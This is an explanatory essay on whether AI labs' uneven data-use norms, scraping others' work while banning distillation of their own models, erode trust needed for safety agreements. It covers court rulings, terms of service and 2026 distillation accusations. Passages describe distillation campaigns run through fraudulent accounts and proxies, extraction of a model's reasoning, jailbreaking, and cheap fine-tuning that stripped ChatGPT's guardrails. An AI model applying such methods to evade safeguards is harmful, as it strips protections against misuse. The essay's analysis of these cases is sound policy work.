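# Consistent data-use norms and reciprocity as conditions for safety agreements between AI labs

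## What is the claim that links data use to safety agreements?

The claim is that AI labs will find it harder to cooperate on safety if they apply one rule about data to themselves and another to their rivals, because the rivals will trust them less. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. They train these models on enormous amounts of text, images and code, most of which other people produced, but forbid competitors to train on the models' outputs. They also have reasons to cooperate on safety, since one lab's precautions achieve little if another lab releases an equally capable model without them.

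OpenAI's conduct is an example of the two rules. When The New York Times sued the company over its use of news articles, OpenAI (2024) answered that training on publicly available internet material is fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without the owner's permission. It let publishers opt out, but presented this as good citizenship rather than a legal duty. Its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), later urged the White House to protect the "freedom to learn" from copyrighted material. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that in September 2026 OpenAI accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models on a wide scale. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that US firms press for enforcement against foreign copying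 while they defend their own data collection as fair use.

### Terms

Distillation, the practice OpenAI complained of, means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains a "student" model to respond in the same way. The student acquires much of the teacher's ability for far less money and time. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which six large US AI companies share safety and security information. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) distinguishes authorized distillation, which happens inside one company or under a permissive licence, from "adversarial" distillation, which often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) likewise calls the method legitimate and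 notes that labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The US labs therefore object to others distilling their models without permission, not to the technique itself.

A data-use norm is a rule, written or customary, about what people may do with data or with a model's outputs. Examples include fair use and terms of service that forbid customers to train a competing model.

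Norm consistency means that a lab follows the same rule it applies to others in similar cases. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may be an example. Stan (2026) writes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that founder Zhang Yiming reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. A lab can also become consistent by no longer forbidding others to do what it does itself.

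Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and a breach with a proportionate response. It differs from consistency in that it depends on what the other lab has done, rather than on whether a lab's conduct matches its own demands. If ByteDance kept its ban regardless of what its rivals did, the ban was consistent but not reciprocal. A lab that distilled only those competitors that had distilled its own models would be acting reciprocally, whether or not the result was good.

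A safety agreement is an arrangement in which labs share safety information, test each other's models or accept common limits. An informal understanding between two research teams can qualify, even without a contract.

### Three asymmetries

Complaints about double standards in AI tend to run together three relationships that bear on safety agreements in different ways.

One data-use relationship is between a lab and the creators whose work it uses. In *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, an essay for the privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2025) recounted allegations that OpenAI scraped news articles, used the text of copyrighted books and transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, in many cases without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books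 in bulk from pirate libraries.

A lab also applies a different standard to its rivals. It trains on whatever it considers itself entitled to use but forbids competitors to train on what it sells. Both are in the same business, and a lab that accuses a rival now could later be accused itself.

The remaining asymmetry is in how labs treat different classes of rival, above all US and Chinese labs. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to its model Claude in China, citing national security, yet it shares technical evidence about distillation with other AI labs. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House proposed sorting countries into three tiers, with China and a few aligned states in a tier that could not obtain "democratic AI systems". Security may justify this difference in treatment but does not remove it. Beijing has a similar grievance against US firms, which it accused in July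 2026 of building on Chinese material, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Only a lab's treatment of its rivals, whether as a group or class by class, is a direct dealing between labs. Novelists and newspapers are not parties to safety agreements, so a lab's treatment of them can affect another lab's willingness to cooperate only through reputation, as a sign of how the lab treats people who have little power to stop it. That sign is weak when the other lab has done much the same thing, because conduct common to the whole industry does not help distinguish reliable partners from unreliable ones. The two kinds of treatment can overlap. Google owns YouTube, so if OpenAI did transcribe YouTube videos against the site's terms, it wronged a competitor as well as the people who made the videos.

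### Four steps

Put in full, the claim has four steps:

1. Labs apply data-use norms unevenly.
2. Other labs regard the unevenness as unfair, or as informative about how a lab will behave in other matters.
3. Those other labs come to trust it less.
4. A shortage of trust, and not the law or the pursuit of profit, is what limits safety agreements.

Any of these can be false while the rest are true, and the evidence for them is of very unequal quality.

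Whether the norms are uneven depends on whether scraping and distillation are "like cases". In February 2026, Anthropic complained that three Chinese labs had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and breached its terms of service and regional restrictions. A lab whose rule is "do not obtain data by deception" can scrape the open web and still call itself consistent. The Frontier Model Forum gives another reason to treat distillation as a special case, which is that a student model may acquire the teacher's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. But Lehane defended OpenAI's training by arguing that models extract patterns from works and do not reproduce them for the public, and a lab that trained a student model on ChatGPT's answers could make the same argument.

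The next step is how other labs react, which could happen through two mechanisms. A lab that feels unfairly treated may want to punish the offender, even at some cost to itself. A lab indifferent to fairness may still trust the offender less to keep a promise that becomes inconvenient. Direct evidence of either reaction is thin, because most of the people who have complained of hypocrisy do not run labs. Sherman studies privacy and technology policy, and the mockery that Lichtenberg collected came largely from online commentators. Chinese sources offer more relevant evidence. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. China's commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral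 and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry and the state-controlled newspaper that published Chen and Zhang's article both have their own reasons to say such things, but their statements show that the Chinese side openly contests the rule.

The position is nearly the reverse among US labs. Mahmood testified to Congress in April 2026 that all the major US AI companies had accused Chinese firms of distilling their models. Companies that share both the practice and the complaint have little right to resent each other for it, and the shared grievance may even bring them closer. If uneven norms do damage, most of it would probably be between US and Chinese labs.

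The most useful account of how trust is lost is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote while working at OpenAI. They treat trust as one party's confidence that another will cooperate by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safe and responsible development. Trust in this sense is specific to one kind of conduct, so a lab could expect a competitor to scrape every page it can reach and still expect it to give warning of a dangerous flaw. A competitor's data use reduces this trust only if the observing lab generalises from data to safety, which it may not do. Askell and colleagues also describe vicious cycles in which a company that visibly trusts another less gives the other reason to trust it less. They add that some readiness to forgive can keep a misunderstanding from starting such a cycle.

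The remaining assumption is that a lack of trust is what keeps labs from cooperating. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues instead that labs hold back because they fear antitrust liability. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation that focused on publicly released models, and Felstead suggested that worry about regulators might explain the limit. Distrust could also explain it, since a lab that was nervous about letting a competitor handle an unreleased model would have set the same limit, so the evaluation doesn't show which explanation is right. Profit is a third possible explanation. If being first to market is profitable enough, a lab may cut corners on safety even when it is sure that its competitors will not.

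### From sharing information to pausing together

How much trust an agreement requires depends on what the labs agree to do. Felstead's article describes several forms of collaboration, which run roughly as follows from light to demanding:

- Information sharing. Labs exchange evaluation methods, alignment techniques (ways of making models behave as intended) and good practices. A lab that gives more than it receives loses little.
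- Incident reporting. Labs tell an authority or each other about safety failures after they have happened, and perhaps about near misses. The reporting lab admits a fault that a competitor could exploit.
- Cross-testing. Each lab examines the other's models for dangerous behaviour. With released models this is a modest step, while with unreleased ones it exposes commercial secrets.
- Common standards. Labs adopt shared technical rules for safety evaluation and for managing models, which constrain what each of them does later.
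- Coordinated pauses. Labs stop developing a type of model when one of them detects a dangerous capability, and resume once adequate safeguards exist.

The order is approximate. A loose common standard requires less of a lab than opening an unreleased model to a competitor's testers. Felstead also lists pooled computing resources, which could go almost anywhere in the order. A pause belongs more clearly at the far end, because a lab that pauses while its competitor secretly carries on may lose its lead for good.

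### Precondition or contributing factor

The claim has a strong and a weak version, which require different evidence. In the strong version, labs cannot reach safety agreements unless they apply data-use norms consistently. In the weak version, consistency makes agreements more likely or deeper but is not necessary.

The framework of Askell and colleagues favours the weaker version. They name five things that make cooperation more likely. Trust is one. The others are large gains from cooperating together, small losses from cooperating alone, small gains from exploiting a partner who cooperates, and large losses when nobody cooperates. Let p be the probability that the other lab will cooperate. Let a be the payoff when both labs cooperate, b the payoff to a lab that cooperates alone, c the payoff to a lab that exploits a cooperating partner, and d the payoff when neither cooperates. In a single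 encounter it is rational to cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

When a is greater than c and d is greater than b, this rearranges into a minimum level of trust:

p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 4, c = 3 and d = 2. For information sharing, where cooperating alone does little harm, let b = 1.5, which makes the minimum level of trust one third. For a coordinated pause, where cooperating alone could be ruinous, let b = −7, which raises the minimum to nine tenths. If a quarrel over data lowers a lab's trust in its competitor from 0.95 to 0.8, the pause is no longer rational, but information sharing still is. If a lab gains more from exploiting a partner than from mutual cooperation, say c = 5, no level of trust is enough in a single encounter, and consistent data-use norms would not make the agreement rational.

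Consistency is also only one of the things that affect p. A lab's record of keeping safety promises is more direct evidence of whether it will keep the next one than its attitude to scraped text is.

Another weakness of the strong version is that one counterexample defeats it. OpenAI and Anthropic held their joint evaluation in the same year that OpenAI lobbied for its freedom to learn from copyrighted work and Anthropic settled with the authors. Consistent treatment of creators was therefore not a precondition for two US labs to test each other's released models. A narrower form of the strong version could still hold for demanding agreements, which require a high minimum level of trust, and for agreements between US and Chinese labs, where the accusations run in both directions.

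## What data do labs take from others, and what do they forbid others to take?

Labs rely mostly on copyright law when they take data and on contracts when they forbid others to take it. A lab needs the owner's permission or a legal exception to train on books or news articles. To stop a rival from training on its model's outputs, it usually invokes terms the rival accepted when opening an account. A lab can therefore win a copyright case over its own training data and still forbid customers to train on its model's outputs.

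### Fair use in court

US judges weigh four factors when they decide whether an unauthorised use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. They are more likely to find a use fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose. According to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright 'Fair Use' Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025), technology companies argue that their systems study copyrighted material to learn to create new content. Copyright owners answer that the companies copy their work to produce substitutes for it.

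Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was highly transformative and therefore fair, and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use. PC Gamer too broadly described the ruling as approval of Anthropic's "scraping", since the case concerned books, not the open web.

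Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, which had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Meta won mainly because the thirteen authors who sued offered no useful evidence that the models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model can flood the market with competing works. He wrote that training on protected books without permission will often be illegal. His decision applied only to those thirteen authors, and neither ruling binds other judges.

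Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. The company agreed to pay the $1.5 billion instead, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). The settlement covers past claims but does not license future training. It also ended the case before an appeal court could review Alsup's view that training is fair use.

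An appeals court ruled on AI training in September 2026, in a dispute between two competitors. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate decision on whether such training can be fair use. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters owns the "headnotes" in its Westlaw database, which are its editors' short summaries of points of law. A contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the use was not fair, because ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The court upheld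 a lower court's finding of infringement for 2,243 headnotes.

The ruling leaves open whether training a chatbot is fair use, because ROSS's tool retrieved existing passages instead of writing new ones. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court stressed this distinction, but that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test how far its reasoning extends almost immediately. Of the three rulings, ROSS is the closest to a distillation dispute, because one company used a rival's product to train a substitute for it. But human editors wrote the headnotes, so Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce. Labs have a much weaker claim to own what their models write, because US copyright law requires a human author.

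### Competitor clauses

Because of that weakness, labs depend on competitor clauses, the terms of service that forbid customers to use a model to build or train a competing one. In 2025, the clauses of the four large US labs had the same aim but differed in breadth.

- OpenAI's terms gave customers ownership of the output but forbade them to use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Its business agreement made exceptions, for instance for models that sort or classify data, provided that the customer did not distribute them.
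- Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, including by training competing models. This is wider than OpenAI's wording, because a competing product need not be a model.
- Google's terms for developers who use its Gemini models forbade them to develop competing models. Its general terms of service went further and banned the use of AI-generated content from Google's services to develop machine learning models at all, whether or not they compete with Google's.
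- xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which has since become SpaceXAI, likewise barred customers from using its service to develop competing models.

None of these clauses defines precisely what counts as competing. A company that trains a customer-service chatbot on Claude's answers might or might not be a competitor, and Anthropic decides first because it can close the account. It closed OpenAI's account in 2025.

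A contract also binds only those who agree to it. If a customer legitimately publishes ChatGPT's answers on a website and another lab scrapes the site, that lab may never have accepted OpenAI's terms. Website owners face the same problem when AI labs scrape their sites, though some have tried to enforce their terms. Lichtenberg mentions a case in which Reddit accused Anthropic of breaching its user agreement by scraping the site.

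Anthropic bans sales in China, so a Chinese lab that trains on Claude's answers may breach both that ban and the competitor clause, while a US lab breaches only the clause.

### The accusations of early 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). The company set them out in a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of US labs. OpenAI alleged in the memo, as quoted by The News International, that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. Reuters asked DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, for comment and received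 no immediate reply.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published a report the same month on what it called model extraction, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Google did not name the organisations responsible, but Mahmood cited the report to support his testimony about Chinese companies.

Anthropic gave the most detailed account on 23 February. It said the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in its complaint had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed these to three Chinese labs: more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

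The labs accessed Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell it to customers who cannot buy it directly. Anthropic reported that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network opened another.

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces training data for a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric to supply scores for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers. DeepSeek also collected inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thought would help DeepSeek steer its own models away from censored topics. Moonshot concentrated on coding, computer vision and agents that can operate a computer. MiniMax focused on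 coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is stronger evidence than similarity between models' answers, but Anthropic described it without publishing the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. When Lichtenberg wrote the next day, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three labs, so they had no trial at which to contest the evidence.

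Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic had sent a letter accusing Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, of a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic published a much higher count for Alibaba, which the US radio station WDEZ reported on its website.

| Accused lab | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic's figure appeared |
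|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba (22 April to 5 June) | over 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba (May to July) | over 151 million | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their figures could count some exchanges twice. The number of exchanges is also a crude measure of what a lab gained, because a short request for a grade and a long worked solution each count as one.

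### The dispute over Kimi K3

The US government had by then taken up the labs' complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo in April. In it, he accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and "jailbreaking" US models (tricking them into ignoring their restrictions). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander".

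In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's recently released Fable model to develop its own newly launched model, Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* quoted his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling US models, which let it switch quickly between ways of accessing them. He gave no details of how the government knew this, and Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication.

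*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic public reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China also rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently.

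Xian's argument works well against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but less well against the idea that Moonshot used them to improve a nearly finished model. Developers usually add this kind of data late in training, and fine-tuning can take only days. The argument also leaves open whether Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from older Claude models. The outside experts Shen quoted raised a separate legal objection, pointing out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so distillation would not have been theft of intellectual property even if it had happened.

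Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the charge in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. They also named DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and asserted that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

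The advisory gives the accusations official backing, but parts of it are open to doubt. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek did release later versions of R1 and V3, but the two US models still came out after the period the agencies gave. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs is very different from using fake accounts to reach Claude.

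Anthropic's evidence gives the K3 charge some indirect support. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company said that one case of illicit distillation involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported that Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven China-based labs, all aimed at generally available models and not at Mythos, which suggests that the model in that case was Fable. It remains unclear how much of K3's ability came from Fable, and even proof of a distillation campaign would not settle that.

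### Musk's testimony

The accusations so far concern Chinese labs, but at least one US lab has also distilled a competitor's models. On 30 April 2026, at the Oakland trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyers questioned him about xAI's methods. He admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026).

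The admission is in one respect stronger evidence than anything against the Chinese labs, because xAI's own head made it under oath and against his own interest. But it is much vaguer. Semafor's report does not give the number of exchanges or identify which xAI models benefited, and it does not suggest that xAI used fake accounts. The admission therefore cannot show that xAI behaved as Anthropic says MiniMax did, but it does show that distillation of rivals' models was not confined to China. Semafor described the practice as common in the industry, though less and less accepted.

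xAI has been on the other side of the complaint too. Mahmood listed it among the US companies that had accused Chinese firms, and the security agencies counted its Grok models among those that Chinese labs had distilled.

### Customers' data

Labs also receive data from people who use their models, including unpublished research, business plans and private conversations. The labs' terms limit how they may use this data, but customers can rarely check whether a lab complies. Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on the chats of users who permit this in their settings, while its commercial terms prohibit training on business customers' content.

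Some of the distillation cases also involved customers' data. According to WDEZ, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had routed live conversations with their own customers through Claude and trained on its replies, and that some of these conversations contained sensitive information. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had displayed Claude's answers as though its own Kimi model had written them. If this is right, customers were unknowingly sending their messages to Anthropic.

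Anthropic itself came under suspicion after announcing in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had discovered a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

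Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. Independent discovery is also plausible, since two groups that search similar genetic data may well find the same thing. But Anthropic holds the records that could settle the matter, which would show what went into Claude's training and who opened which transcripts, and the Copenhagen researchers could not inspect them.

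## Do the labs hold others to a rule they do not follow themselves?

The labs do this with some rules but not others, so a charge of double standards must specify the rule. A simple test of consistency is to state the rule without naming any company, then ask whether the lab still accepts it when it works against the lab. A permission, such as "anyone may train on public material", works against a lab when others train on what it produces, and a prohibition does so when it forbids something the lab wants.

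A lab can word a rule generally and still tailor it to its own position. The rule "Nobody may train on a language model's outputs without permission" names no company, but it protects only companies that sell language models. To be consistent, the lab also has to give a reason for the rule and accept whatever else that reason supports. If the reason is that models cost a great deal to build, then labs should also need permission to train on a newspaper's investigations, which are expensive to produce too.

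### Four rules and five cases

Labs and their critics have appealed to at least four rules:

- Learn from anything accessible. Anyone may train on material that the public can obtain, free or for payment.
- Respect the source's terms. Nobody may use material in a way that its owner forbids.
- Gain no access by deceit. Nobody may obtain material under a false identity.
- Make no substitute for the source. Nobody may use material to build something that competes with it.

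The table shows how they apply to five cases. The scraper collects public pages without logging in and does not disguise its crawler, but the sites' terms forbid scraping. The paid account is in the lab's own name, and the lab has accepted a competitor clause. Benchmarking means putting test questions to a rival's model and comparing its scores with those of the lab's own model.

| Case | Learn from anything accessible | Respect the source's terms | Gain no access by deceit | Make no substitute |
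|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping websites | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Disputed |
| Using pirated books | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, read narrowly | Disputed |
| Distilling through fake accounts | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the new model competes |
| Distilling through a paid account | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if the new model competes |
| Benchmarking a rival's model | Allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

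A lab that follows the first rule has no grounds to object to any distiller. It could narrow "accessible" to mean accessible to that particular user, which would exclude Chinese labs that Anthropic refuses to serve. But the owner of a website that blocks a lab's crawler could then object on the same grounds to that lab using the site's content.

A rule that labs must respect the source's terms would forbid both kinds of distillation and much of what the labs have done themselves. It can even forbid some benchmarking. The licence for Aya Expanse, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, prohibited generating outputs for commercial purposes, including to benchmark products (Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024).

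The rule against deceit forbids fake accounts but nothing else in the table. It permits downloading pirated books only because the downloader usually deceives nobody, which is suspiciously convenient for a lab that downloaded them. A broader rule against obtaining material by wrongful means would forbid both fake accounts and pirated books. Anthropic broke that broader rule when it built its library, though after paying $1.5 billion it could say that it now accepts the rule.

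The last rule creates a difficulty for labs because news publishers and authors say that the labs' own chatbots replace their work. A lab that invokes this rule against a distiller has to explain why a model trained on the lab's answers competes with the lab, while the lab's own model, which summarises the news, doesn't compete with newspapers.

Benchmarking looks harmless under nearly every rule, and Musk told the court in Oakland that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", according to TechRound. Comparing two sets of scores doesn't train a model, but the boundary between benchmarking and distillation is blurred. A lab that uses a rival's model to grade its own model's answers and then trains on the grades, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, is distilling in the broad sense of the word. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explicitly counts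 using a model as a judge in reinforcement learning as distillation.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Sherman accused OpenAI of this double standard after the company suggested that DeepSeek had distilled its models. He argued that OpenAI treats unauthorised use of its own outputs as a threat to fair markets and national security, but maintains that people whose data it uses without permission have suffered no harm. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* added that AI companies facing lawsuits over their data do not deny collecting it, but claim that they are allowed to. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*, made the same complaint about Google, which had scraped the internet for years before it protested about attempts to clone Gemini.

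Sherman also attacked the common argument that labs must scrape because nobody can build a large language model without enormous amounts of data. He replied that companies need the data only because they choose to build these models, so the need cannot settle whether they may take it. The argument also fails the consistency test, because a Chinese lab with too few advanced chips could argue just as sincerely that it needs distillation to keep up.

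Labs argue in court that training on scraped data is fair use, but they use their terms of service to deny competitors a similar argument. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, call this an "uncomfortable asymmetry". Training a new model on an old one's outputs seems to them just the kind of transformative use that the labs defend when they train on other people's work. The labs' position is in one way weaker than that of the authors who sue them, because those authors own what they wrote.

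The labs' hypocrisy does not excuse the distillers, and Sherman accepts that the theft of US companies' intellectual property is a real problem. A lab that ignores websites' terms cannot reasonably expect rivals to respect its terms out of principle, but it can still object to fraud.

Labs also differ in how exposed they are to the charge of inconsistency. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta allowed this but required developers who did it to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. This brought its treatment of model outputs closer to the freedom it claims for its own training. Yet that same summer Meta refused to let Apple scrape Facebook for AI training, so it still denied others the freedom it claims for itself when the data comes from websites.

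### The labs' distinctions

Labs and their defenders reply that distillation campaigns differ from scraping because they involve fraud, breach of contract, evasion of access controls and the loss of safeguards.

Fraud is the most defensible distinction. An article in War on the Rocks argued that the Chinese labs' systematic deception, including their use of fabricated identities, is objectionable, but distillation as such is not. A lab can accept a rule against such deception for itself, since the complaints about scraping that Sherman collected concern permission, not false names. Chinese labs may have used proxies because Anthropic would not sell to them, but that does not excuse the deceit. However, this argument gives a lab no grounds to object to a rival that distils through an honest paid account.

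Labs rely on contracts to cover that case. Their customers agree to a competitor clause, so a rival that trains on the outputs breaches its contract. But many websites' terms forbid scraping too, and Sherman writes that some of OpenAI's data collection directly violated other companies' terms. The labs can answer in part that a notice on a website does not bind everyone who reads the page. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim against Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in.

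In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says it led the industry in giving organisations ways to state how its crawlers may use their content. This shows some respect for owners' wishes, but publishers have to act to keep their material out of training. OpenAI does not give rivals the same terms, which would let them train on its outputs until it objected.

Evading access controls is closely related to fraud. When Anthropic closes a distiller's account and a proxy network replaces it with another, the distiller knows it is unwelcome. A lab can consistently object to this if its own crawlers stay away from sites that block them, so on this point the answer depends on how each lab's crawlers have behaved.

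Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the danger multiplies if the developer releases the model openly. This loss of safeguards has no real counterpart in scraping, since a newspaper article has no safety training.

People outside the industry could share this safety concern, but it is not how the labs separate acceptable distillation from unacceptable distillation. A student model built through an honest paid account could be just as dangerous as one built through fake accounts, and a distiller that used fake accounts might add good safeguards of its own. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identifies an attack by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms, which is a test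 of permission rather than safety. Safeguards can also disappear without distillation. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of customisation, through OpenAI's own service, produced a version of ChatGPT without guardrails.

### The legal status of distillation

US officials and companies often call distillation theft. Sokhansanj considers the kinds of property a distiller might have stolen and finds that none fits well.

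Copyright protects a model's code, but a distiller sees only the model's answers, which have no human author and so no copyright. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) compares a distiller to a student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and builds a condensed course from them. The comparison fits a distiller with a paid account better than one with a fake account, because students don't need false names to attend a public lecture.

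Sokhansanj argues that distillation does not in itself copy a patented implementation or use a patented method, and he notes that the labs have not claimed otherwise.

Trade secret law comes closer, but it protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to hide. Labs do keep their models' inner workings secret, but anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers. The labs' best argument is that thousands of coordinated accounts reveal more than any normal customer could learn. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a similar claim to proceed against a company accused of scraping life insurance quotes on a huge scale. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not extend to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

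He would take a different view if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, but he knows of no evidence that they have. Anthropic reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's step-by-step reasoning. A reconstruction is not the hidden original, but this accusation comes closest to a trade secret claim.

How the distiller gained access also matters. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), a paper on using AI to work out how software functions, explains that trade secret law prohibits reverse engineering only when it requires some other legal violation. The most likely violation is of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding their authorised access.

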